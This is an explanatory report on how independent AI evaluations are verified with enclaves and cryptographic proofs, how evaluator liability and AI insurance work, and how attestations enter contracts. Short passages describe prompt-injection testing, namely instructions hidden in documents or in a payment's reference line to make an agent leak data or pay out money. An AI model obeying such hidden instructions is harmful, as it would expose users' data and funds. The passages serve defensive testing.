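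Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to link a test result to a particular model. The evaluator sends its encrypted test into the enclave and the developer sends its encrypted model, so neither sees what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and signs a record containing the result and digests of the test and the model. This record goes into a public log. A customer can later use the model in another enclave, which will not start if the model's digest does not match. Each answer comes with a record linking it to the tested model, so users of online services could check which model answered them.

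The prototype was expensive because it ran on Amazon enclaves that could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the GPU with an ordinary processor and leaves out the added cost of the enclave. The model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, also had to be compressed to fit into memory, so the signed result applied to a somewhat weaker model than the original. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

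Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's protected GPUs slow an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7%, and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. Very large models need several GPUs, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the connections between them.

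Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026) what they believe is the first such test to combine one organisation's closed, frontier-class model with another's secret questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a protected NVIDIA GPU in Google's cloud. The questions, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a reserve set that the benchmark organisation MLCommons held and no model had ever processed. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, encrypted the questions and graded the answers. The Singapore government's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

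Secrecy keeps the questions out of later models' training data. Trask and colleagues cite other researchers' strong evidence that about half of the 31 models they examined had been trained on leaked test questions. An enclave lets an evaluator keep its questions secret without relying on the developer's promise not to store them.

The pilot was designed to let each side check that the other's software could not leak data. But Google's model depended on proprietary code that would have been too difficult to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it, and AVERI accepted this. An enclave also protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave's report, and the researchers acknowledge that this last role required more trust in Google. The arrangement was still better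 than sending the questions to Google in plain text, but an insurer might reasonably want a different company to run the cloud.

The hardware also has a weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that enclave makers have gained speed partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This matters if the developer runs the test in its own data centre, where its staff have physical access to the machines.

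Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing cost. Evaluators who get only a few days with a model would struggle to fit this work in.

### Proving a test with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof offers similar assurance without relying on a chip manufacturer. It lets a developer prove that a model with a given digest produced a given answer, without revealing the model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, made such a proof for every answer in a test and bundled the proofs with the score. A customer can later pick an answer it received and challenge the provider to prove that the same model produced it.

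A customer would need to challenge only a sample of the answers. Suppose a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers. If the customer challenged 100 answers at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%. This works only if the provider does not know in advance which answers the customer will challenge.

Proving an answer takes much longer than generating it. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove the single step in which a language model with only 250,000 parameters produces one token. Proving has since become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system called zkLLM that needs 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured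 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the 100 challenges above would take about 11 hours to prove.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs for audits in which the auditor chooses a text and the developer proves how well a fixed model performs on it. It reports a time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text. That excludes a longer step, fixing the model's weights in advance so that the developer can't change them, which takes at least 124 seconds per billion parameters.

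A newer system, FlashProve, takes 0.56 trillionths of a second to prove each token for each parameter the model uses, according to *Sable* (2026). For a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token, proving a 1,000-token exchange would take about 11 seconds, and proving a test of 1,000 such exchanges would take about three hours on one GPU, which is affordable. But the figure comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens, and the work per token grows with length, so proving the long tasks that evaluators now give AI agents would cost far more.

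Song also objects that systems like FlashProve prove the calculations of a simplified model that uses whole numbers, while the commercial service uses ordinary rounded decimals. The two can give different answers, in which case an honest provider could not produce a proof. Song's own method checks a random sample of the original calculations, but at its default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computing and still pass.

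Neither enclaves nor proofs show how many attempts a developer made before publishing a result. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Each of those scores could have had a valid proof. South and colleagues accept the broader point that such an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

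### When an evaluator owes something to a stranger

If Calder tests Larch 3 carelessly, Northlight can sue Calder for breach of contract. The insurer has no contract with Calder, so it would usually have to show that Calder owed it a legal duty to take care.

The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 signed copies. The firm knew that Stern would show them to lenders, but didn't know which ones. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but Stern was insolvent. Ultramares lent Stern money after seeing a copy, and lost it when Stern went bankrupt.

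The court rejected Ultramares' negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that accountants would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a fraud claim to go to a new trial, because an accountant who certifies something without genuinely believing it can be liable even to strangers. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that signed an attestation for a test it never ran could be liable to outsiders who relied on the attestation, even if its only contract was with the developer.

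American law still varies by state. Since *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* in 1985, New York has required the accountant to have known the report's particular purpose, known which party intended to rely on it, and done something that linked the accountant to that party. In a companion case, the court let a bank's claim proceed because the accountants had dealt with the bank directly.

Many other states follow the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under its rule, someone who carelessly supplies false information can owe a duty to a limited group of people they intend to inform, or know their client intends to inform, even if they don't know each member's name. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, adopted this approach for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* in 1992. Under English law, too, the duty depends on whether the adviser knew who would use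 the advice and for what. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no such duty to members of the public who bought its shares.

There seems to be no published decision yet on an evaluator of AI models, so we can partly only guess how courts would apply these rules. If Calder simply posted its attestation online, an insurer that found it would probably have a weak claim. If Calder knew that Northlight wanted the attestation for three hospital insurers, those insurers would have a stronger claim, at least outside New York. If Calder answered their questions directly, that would help them in New York too. A digital signature alone probably changes little, because thousands of strangers can use it to check the record without Calder knowing who they are. Addressing the record to a named insurer would be much stronger evidence that Calder intended that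 insurer to rely on it. The list of specified parties in a SOC 2 report also helps an auditor limit who may rely on the report.

An evaluator can try to avoid liability with a disclaimer, such as a statement that only Northlight may rely on the findings. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), a bank gave a careless reference for a customer, but the claim against it failed because the reference was given "without responsibility". A disclaimer will not normally excuse fraud, and English courts can now refuse to enforce an unreasonable one. A disclaimer also makes the export less useful, since an insurer may doubt a conclusion if the evaluator won't accept responsibility for it.

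A reliance letter is the usual compromise in property and corporate deals. In it, the evaluator allows a named outsider to rely on the report for a stated purpose. In return, the outsider accepts the report's limits and a cap on what it can claim. In the fictional attestation, Calder's $150,000 fee is 6% of its annual revenue, so its revenue is $2.5 million. If Calder gave ten insurers letters with separate caps of $1 million, it could owe $10 million, or four years' revenue. A single $1 million cap shared by all ten would be safer for Calder, but if they all claimed in full, each would get $100,000.

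These rules concern financial losses. Courts have been more willing to protect strangers who suffer physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped while wearing new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. She had no contract with the publisher, but a California appeal court let her sue it for carelessly endorsing the shoes. A patient harmed by a hospital's chatbot might try a similar argument against an evaluator that had publicly endorsed it as safe. The patient could rely much less on Calder's narrow conclusion about chemical weapons.

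## Attestations as a condition of insurance

An insurer may have nobody to sue if it relies on a careless attestation, so it has to decide in advance how much weight to give an attestation. Suppose a company sells a customer-service chatbot built on Larch 3. The company asks for $10 million of liability cover and sends the insurer Calder's attestation.

The underwriter, who judges the risk for the insurer, first decides whether to offer cover. She might refuse if the company runs Larch 3 with reduced safeguards, a setup Calder did not test. If she accepts, she sets the premium by estimating how often claims will arise and how much they will cost, then adding the insurer's expenses and a margin. She sets a limit on what the insurer will pay, and perhaps a lower "sublimit" for losses she finds hard to judge. She can also exclude other losses and attach conditions, such as keeping Northlight's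 filters on and reporting any change of model.

Calder's attestation would help her set the policy's conditions more than its price. It names the exact filters that Calder tested, but knowing how often a model answers prohibited questions about chemical weapons would barely help her estimate how often it will promise customers refunds they aren't entitled to.

Underwriters have little other data on AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, most answers about AI rested on opinion rather than data, according to Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Losses also vary widely in size. A false statement by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812, while a solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google over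 a false AI-generated search summary.

### What a strict test does to the price

Suppose that every loss costs $10 million and that an insurer gets equal numbers of safer and riskier applicants. Safer ones have a 1% chance of a loss each year, and riskier ones 5%. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone at least 3% × $10 million = $300,000 a year to cover its expected losses, before its own costs and profit. That is a bad deal for safer applicants, whose expected loss is only $100,000 each. If they all went elsewhere, which economists call adverse selection, the insurer would have to charge the remaining applicants at least $500,000.

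Suppose an evaluator tests 100 safer and 100 riskier applicants, and passes 95 of the safer ones and 30 of the riskier ones. The average risk among those who pass is (95 × 1% + 30 × 5%) ÷ 125 = 1.96%, so the expected loss falls to $196,000. If a more lenient evaluator passes 90 of the riskier applicants, the average is (95 × 1% + 90 × 5%) ÷ 185, or about 2.95%.

| | No test | Strict test | Lenient test |
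|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass, out of 200 | n/a | 125 | 185 |
| Expected yearly loss per customer who passes | $300,000 (all applicants) | $196,000 | $295,000 |
| Expected yearly loss per customer who fails | n/a | $473,000 | $367,000 |

An insurer can charge companies that pass the strict test $104,000 less than it would charge without a test. With the lenient test, the discount can be only about $5,000, which gives a safer company little reason to pay for an evaluation or better safeguards.

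The insurer does much worse if it doesn't know that the evaluator is lenient. It would charge 185 customers $196,000 each and collect about $36 million, but should expect to pay out about $55 million. It might not discover the leniency for years. It would expect an average of between three and four losses a year, and leniency would raise that to between five and six. But if losses are independent, five or more would happen in about 30% of years even if the insurer's assumption about risk were correct.

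The saving on premiums may also be too small to pay for a good evaluation. The $104,000 saving is less than Calder's $150,000 fee and well below the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at their lowest assurance level. An attestation makes more financial sense if the policy is larger, if the company can also show it to customers, or if insurers refuse to cover anyone without one.

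The pass rates here are invented. Nobody seems to have published anything comparable for real evaluations, because insurers have too few claims to know which AI systems were risky.

### The generative-AI exclusions

Most businesses that use AI rely on ordinary insurance, such as general liability, professional liability and cyber policies. Many neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC with co-authors from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may fall under silent cover. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies, which AIUC does sell. Even so, insurers that never asked about AI when they set their prices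 are unlikely to have priced it accurately.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, describes the two main forms. CG 40 47 excludes generative AI from coverage for bodily injury and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes it only from coverage for personal and advertising injury. A company whose chatbot defamed a competitor could therefore lose coverage under either form, but if a customer were hurt following the chatbot's instructions, only CG 40 47 would remove coverage.

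Insurers do not have to use the forms. Allen reports that more than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. However, an insurer that files for an exclusion may never apply it. AIG told a state regulator that it had no plans to apply its exclusion, and a spokesman said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. The number of filings therefore does not measure how many customers have lost cover.

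Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could then leave a defendant without cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

Allen also cites a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This probably makes the retreat look larger than it is, because insurers have always divided risks among different policies. A company that wants cover for stolen money, for example, has long needed a crime policy. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, using finer categories. They separated threats that insurers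 expressly cover from silent exposures, active exclusions, and risks that conventional private insurance cannot take on.

A blanket exclusion removes cover even from companies with excellent test results, so an attestation doesn't help them. Insurers could instead restore cover for customers who provide evidence. The insurer QBE does something similar by covering fines under the EU AI Act only if the customer can demonstrate compliance with the Act's governance rules. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before offering cover.

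The exclusions may still spread. Verisk is considering more optional exclusions, including for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look for other insurers if an insurer imposed them.

### The market in dedicated AI policies

A few companies sell policies written specifically for AI. The table shows the highest limits they have announced for one customer.

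| Seller | Highest limit | What it covers | Main conditions | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | $50 million | Failures of AI agents, such as harmful false information or leaked data | Certification against AIUC-1 | Traditional insurers that AIUC has not named |
| Munich Re | $50 million | Errors by AI models | An agreed level of performance | Munich Re |
| Armilla | $25 million | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Tests of the model and a review of risk management | Lloyd's insurers, including Chaucer and Axis Capital |
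| Testudo | $9.25 million | Other people's claims over generative-AI outputs, including legal costs | The claim must usually arrive while the policy is in force | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |

(The Apollo in the last row is an insurer with no connection to Apollo Research.)

Munich Re has sold its aiSure policy since 2018. The customer and the insurer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular use of AI, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Attestations suit this kind of policy well because the evaluator can measure exactly what the insurer covers. Munich Re did its own evaluation of one AI tool that screens mortgages.

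According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities and checks the customer's risk management against international standards before committing to cover the model. Armilla avoids anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, so a hospital with a diagnostic chatbot would have to find another insurer even if it had a good attestation.

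FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) reports that Armilla increased its coverage limit to $25 million in 2026. Testudo's limit reached $9.25 million when Atrium and QBE joined its backers. Both companies are "coverholders", which sell policies at Lloyd's on behalf of insurers. A coverholder can choose customers and set terms, but the insurers pay the claims.

Cover is hardest to find for companies that use someone else's model. The insurer AXA XL's 2024 generative-AI endorsement covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. According to Allen, this is because an underwriter can check the training data and testing of a company that controls its model. The user of an outside service usually cannot supply this information. An attestation export could provide some of it if it described the version and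 settings the customer uses.

The market for AI insurance is growing. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. The cyber insurer Cowbell has announced that from 1 January 2027 it will offer a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes the policy as covering agents that exceed their authority, expose data or act without a required approval.

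### From the AIUC-1 tests to the ElevenLabs policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links evaluation to insurance more explicitly than its competitors do. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that AIUC ties the cost and availability of its cover directly to audit results. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani, formerly chief operating officer of METR.

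AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The requirements cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Certification takes most companies four to eight weeks, according to Sigman (2026) in *What is AIUC-1?*. Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditing firm AIUC authorised.

Certification starts with scoping, when the vendor chooses which agents to certify, ideally beginning with the riskiest. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. A vendor could certify a low-risk agent that answers questions and leave out one that issues refunds.

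AIUC's staff then look for gaps between the company's controls and the standard, and help fill them. Next, they attack the agent in thousands of simulated situations. They might hide instructions in a document to make the agent leak data, or try to get it to invent a policy. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AI helps run and analyse the tests and people make the final check.

Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says the evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. Schellman (2026) says it collects the audit evidence and writes the detailed report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, but the audit happens once a year. The certificate reflects only the audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too.

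ElevenLabs, whose customers use its AI voice agents for work such as customer support and sales, announced the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1 in February 2026. ElevenLabs reported that its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment". The policy can cover, for example, losses from an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

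ElevenLabs did not say how many of the 5,835 tests its agents failed or how serious the failures were, so the number shows how much testing AIUC did but not how well the agents performed. The announcement also does not give the policy's limit or price, or name an insurer. AIUC says in *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) that the test results persuaded "leading insurers" to offer the policy, but it does not name them either. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the certificate and the policy exist, because AIUC and its customer both describe them, but they can't check whether better results would have lowered the premium.

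It is also unclear how far the certificate applies to agents that ElevenLabs' customers set up themselves. A customer adds its own instructions, data and tools, any of which could introduce a new fault. ElevenLabs advertises that agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way towards certification", which implies that such an agent needs more work before it can get its own certificate. One customer with a voice agent for property inquiries finished that work in four weeks.

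### Who loses money on a bad certificate

AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors, helps companies prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to companies paying the agencies that rate their credit. The auditors face stricter limits than AIUC, which both helps clients prepare and tests them. According to a consultancy's listing on the AWS marketplace, impartiality rules bar an AIUC-1 auditor from also helping its client prepare.

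AIUC's founders reply that insuring the agents it certifies gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it would bear the losses directly. This would be a strong argument if AIUC paid the claims with its own money, but the public evidence suggests that most of the cost of a bad certificate falls on other companies. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, states that traditional insurers currently hold the risk on their balance sheets. This is consistent with AIUC's press release, which mentions unnamed insurers, and with the Hindustan Times report that AIUC has backing from the Lloyd's market.

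Suppose the seller of the policies in the pricing example earns an illustrative 20% commission. If it passed 185 applicants instead of 125, it would sell 60 more policies at $196,000 each and earn about $2.4 million more a year. The insurers backing the policies would expect to lose about $18 million, because they had set the price for a strict test.

AIUC could still suffer from such losses. Insurers often tie part of a seller's commission to the profits on its policies, and they could stop backing AIUC, which might end its business. They also have their own reasons to examine its tests. But a young company under pressure to grow may give more weight to the next sale than to losses that arrive years later. AIUC could answer much of the objection by publishing the share of claims it pays itself and the names of the insurers that pay the rest.

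### How a false statement can void a policy

An insurer that finds a customer misled it may be able to cancel the policy as if it had never existed, without suing anyone. Lawyers call this rescission.

In April 2022, the insurer Travelers issued a $1 million cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS had stated in its application that it used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. *Why Your Cyber Insurance Policy May Already Be Void* (Harmon, 2026) reports that ICS's chief executive had signed both the application and a separate attestation about this control.

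Attackers hit ICS with ransomware in May. According to Browne Jacobson, Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used the second check only for its firewall and not for its server. Travelers denied the claim and sued in July to rescind the policy. In August, ICS agreed that the policy was "null and void, from its inception" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Because ICS gave in, no court decided whether its statements were false or how serious a false statement has to be. American insurers generally have to show that the statement was material, meaning the truth would have affected whether they offered the policy or on what terms. The exact test varies by state, and some states also consider whether the customer meant to deceive.

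Rescission is harsher than refusing a single claim, because the policyholder also loses cover for unrelated accidents. In the ICS case, the agreement ruled out cover for "any person or entity". A business that chose an AI vendor partly because the vendor was insured could find out after an accident that the vendor's policy had been rescinded.

The ICS attestation came from the company's own chief executive. An outside evaluator who tried to log in to the server without the second check would probably have found the problem before Travelers sold the policy. But a company can still make a false statement with a genuine attestation from an outside evaluator. If Northlight updates its output filter in November and sends an insurer Calder's September findings in December as a description of its current product, Northlight's statement is wrong even though it quotes Calder accurately. Copying "independently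 tested and safe" into an application would be even riskier.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Supporters of AI insurance expect it to improve safety as well as pay for accidents. LawAI, which studies AI law and policy, argues that insurers want to reduce risks so that they can offer cheaper policies and win customers, and that once they have sold a policy, they gain from every accident they prevent. Car insurers, for instance, founded a research institute in 1959 whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. Deaths per mile fell greatly over the 20th century, but better roads, medicine and safety laws also contributed, so it is hard to say how much credit insurers deserve.

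Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is worse. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security. In Allen's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for fairly shallow safeguards, and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the attackers.

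Still, insurers have spread some simple precautions. JD Supra notes that more of them began to require multifactor authentication after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which shut down a major American fuel pipeline for several days. Many companies presumably installed it to get cover. The ICS case suggests that insurers' checks could be weak, since Travelers asked for multifactor authentication but seems to have discovered only after ICS was attacked that the company had hardly used it.

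Allen writes that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, which is hard to reconcile with his acceptance of Schwarcz and Wolff's account of what went wrong. He blames the failure on a lack of ways to verify customers' security, of shared data on incidents and of standards that an auditor could check, and argues that AI insurance can succeed if it has all three from the start.

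It is plausible that requiring attestations for insurance reduces losses at AI companies, but this is mostly untested. Evidence from cyber insurance supports the narrower claim that insurers can get many companies to adopt a precaution that is easy to describe and ask about. The safety of an AI agent is much harder to put into a yes-or-no question. There seems to be no published comparison of losses at AI companies with and without an insurer's safety conditions, and the first AIUC-1 policy is less than a year old.

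Competition could also weaken the conditions, as it did in cyber insurance. An insurer that demands a strict evaluation risks losing customers to one that accepts an easier certificate. The stricter insurer can keep the safer customers by offering low enough prices to those who pass, but only if the evaluation separates safer customers from riskier ones.

### Cover for frontier developers

The policies described so far mainly cover particular products, such as a voice agent or a mortgage-screening tool. A frontier developer can cause much larger losses, because thousands of businesses may depend on one of its models.

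OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that Allen cites. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion, five times as much. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of Testudo, said the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialise in AI put these companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have a commercial interest in large estimates, but the gap between liabilities and cover would remain wide even if the estimates were ten times too high.

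Developers leave much of the risk with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, although OpenAI separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can help a developer set money aside for years with large losses, but most of that money still comes from the developer.

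Insurers also worry that one fault will cause many claims at once. In the pricing example, the 125 customers who passed the strict test pay a total of $24.5 million a year, which covers the two or three losses the insurer expects. That works only if the losses are independent. If all 125 use the same model and one update makes every system fail, the insurer owes $1.25 billion, or about 51 years of premiums. An evaluation of each customer's product would reveal this danger only if the attestation named the underlying model and the insurer counted how many customers depended on it.

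Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused by an AI provider's mistake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI insurance policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It proposes separate arrangements for catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of control over an AI system. These could include government support and a fund that the developers jointly own.

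Insurers may also be unable to examine the most capable models, because developers restrict access to them. Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, concluded in June 2026 that underwriters were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Evaluators such as METR and SecureBio have tested models that underwriters could not access. If the evaluators' contracts allowed it, a confidential export could give insurers at least some of the missing evidence. Insurers would still find it difficult to price a low reported risk of sabotage without past losses to compare it with.

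Even a small policy can reassure investors and regulators, since an outside company has examined the risk and staked some of its own money on its judgment. But a developer with a $50 million policy and $20 billion in possible claims has insured 0.25% of them. The insurer loses at most $50 million whether the accident costs $100 million or $20 billion, so it has little financial reason to study the worst accidents in detail.

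Insurance could also discourage people from recording problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that if a company reported a safety problem internally under the September 2026 accord, an insurer might use that problem to deny the company's directors and officers cover against personal claims. The threat might make executives fix a reported problem faster, but it might also make them reluctant to invite an evaluator who would put the problem in writing. A policy could reduce this reluctance by protecting companies that disclose findings promptly and act on them.

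### The CSIS proposals of September 2026

Allen makes four proposals to the American government, none of which is yet federal policy. The policy non-profit Fathom funded the paper and developed the idea behind one proposal, the licensing of evaluators.

Allen proposes starting with a database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, in return for confidentiality and some legal protection. NIST would make the reports anonymous. Allen takes this idea from aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year on a similar basis. Reporting would be compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, which would probably require a new law.

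Allen also wants state insurance regulators and federal agencies to form a working group on the AI exclusions. The group would recommend how broad the exclusions should be, map what businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar requirement for cyber risks in 2019. Some insurers would probably respond by excluding AI, but their customers would find out before an accident.

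For the largest losses, Allen proposes a government backstop modelled on American nuclear insurance. Developers or insurers would pay first, the industry would jointly fund a second layer, and the government would cover losses above that. The AIUC-led report suggests about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions of dollars for the second. Allen would wait for better loss data before setting up the backstop, and advises Congress to define in advance which events qualify. Otherwise, the parties could spend years in court over whether a disaster qualifies.

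The remaining proposal is to license "independent verification organizations", which would check AI systems against measurable standards. Their findings would have defined legal consequences, and insurers could use them in underwriting. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot with up to five of these organizations, due to begin in July 2027. Licensing would help insurers identify recognised evaluators, and the regulator could revoke a careless evaluator's licence. Licensing alone would not stop developers from favouring lenient evaluators. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has raised this objection, which Allen thinks public oversight can largely address.

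Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the problem calls for much intervention. They argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialised market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. Allen answers that better data and verification would bring that market sooner, and that an unused backstop would cost nothing. Allen seems right about the database, which is cheap. But even a backstop that never paid out could lead companies to take more risks, because they would expect the government to cover their worst losses.

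The database and the licensed evaluators would be more useful if someone could connect their records. To learn whether an attestation predicts fewer losses, an insurer needs to know which systems that caused accidents had passed an evaluation, and how many passed without causing any. Anonymous incident reports provide neither. NIST could ask each company which evaluation its system had passed, if any, and evaluators could report how many systems they had tested and how many had passed. With a few years of such data, an insurer could replace the invented pass rates in the pricing example with real ones.

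## Attestations as a condition of partnerships, sales and legal compliance

A customer that connects a supplier's AI to its own systems takes on some of the supplier's risk, much as an insurer does, and can ask for the same evidence. Unlike an insurer, the customer can also reduce the AI's access, switch it off, or buy from another supplier.

### How a requirement enters a deal

The requirement often first appears in a supplier questionnaire, which the buyer's security or purchasing staff send before negotiating. The buyer has promised nothing at this stage, so a supplier that answers "no" to a question about independent testing may hear nothing more.

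A buyer can refuse to sign until it receives an attestation. It can also sign first and make the attestation a condition for starting the service, which lawyers call a condition precedent. The supplier then bears most of the risk that the test runs late or goes badly.

The contract can include a warranty, a promise that a statement is true. "Calder tested this version, and we have sent you the whole report" is a good warranty because both sides can check it. Few suppliers would warrant that "the agent is safe", because the statement is so vague. A buyer can usually claim damages for a false warranty but must show a loss, and the contract may cap the claim at a year's fees, as OpenAI's standard business terms do.

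Because an attestation describes one version of a system on one date, the contract also needs a rule for renewing the attestation, either at fixed intervals or after certain changes. The buyer also needs a right to suspend the service or end the contract if the attestation lapses. Otherwise, it might have to keep using an untested system and wait for a loss before it could claim anything.

### A bank connects an AI agent to its accounts

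Suppose Marlow Bank wants to use an AI agent from Fennel, a small software company. The agent answers customers' questions and can make payments of up to $500 from their accounts. It runs on Larch 3, the model in the fictional attestation described earlier.

Fennel answers the bank's questionnaire with three genuine documents: a SOC 2 report, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI), and Calder's attestation for Larch 3. Marlow mainly worries that a criminal could trick the agent into paying out a stranger's money, for example by hiding an instruction in the reference line of a small incoming payment. None of the three evaluators tested for this. The SOC 2 auditor checked things like who can log in to Fennel's servers, the ISO assessor checked that Fennel has a process for identifying and handling AI risks, and Calder's evaluation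 covered chemical weapons.

Marlow therefore sets its own condition. Before it connects the agent to real accounts, an evaluator must make 3,000 attempts to trigger an unauthorised payment on a copy of the bank's systems, and every attempt must fail. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), or 0.1% for 3,000 attempts. If criminals made 2,000 attempts a month, the bank should allow for about two successes, or losses of $1,000 a month. With a payment limit of $50,000, those two successes could lose it $100,000. The payment limit therefore protects the bank at least as much as the test does, especially since real criminals may be more inventive than the evaluator.

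In the contract, Fennel warrants that the agent in use is the version the evaluator tested, that it has disclosed any earlier failed tests, and that it will report changes to the model, instructions or tools within two working days. Fennel can report a change to Larch 3 only if Northlight tells Fennel about it, so Fennel needs a matching promise from Northlight, a much larger company that may not want to negotiate.

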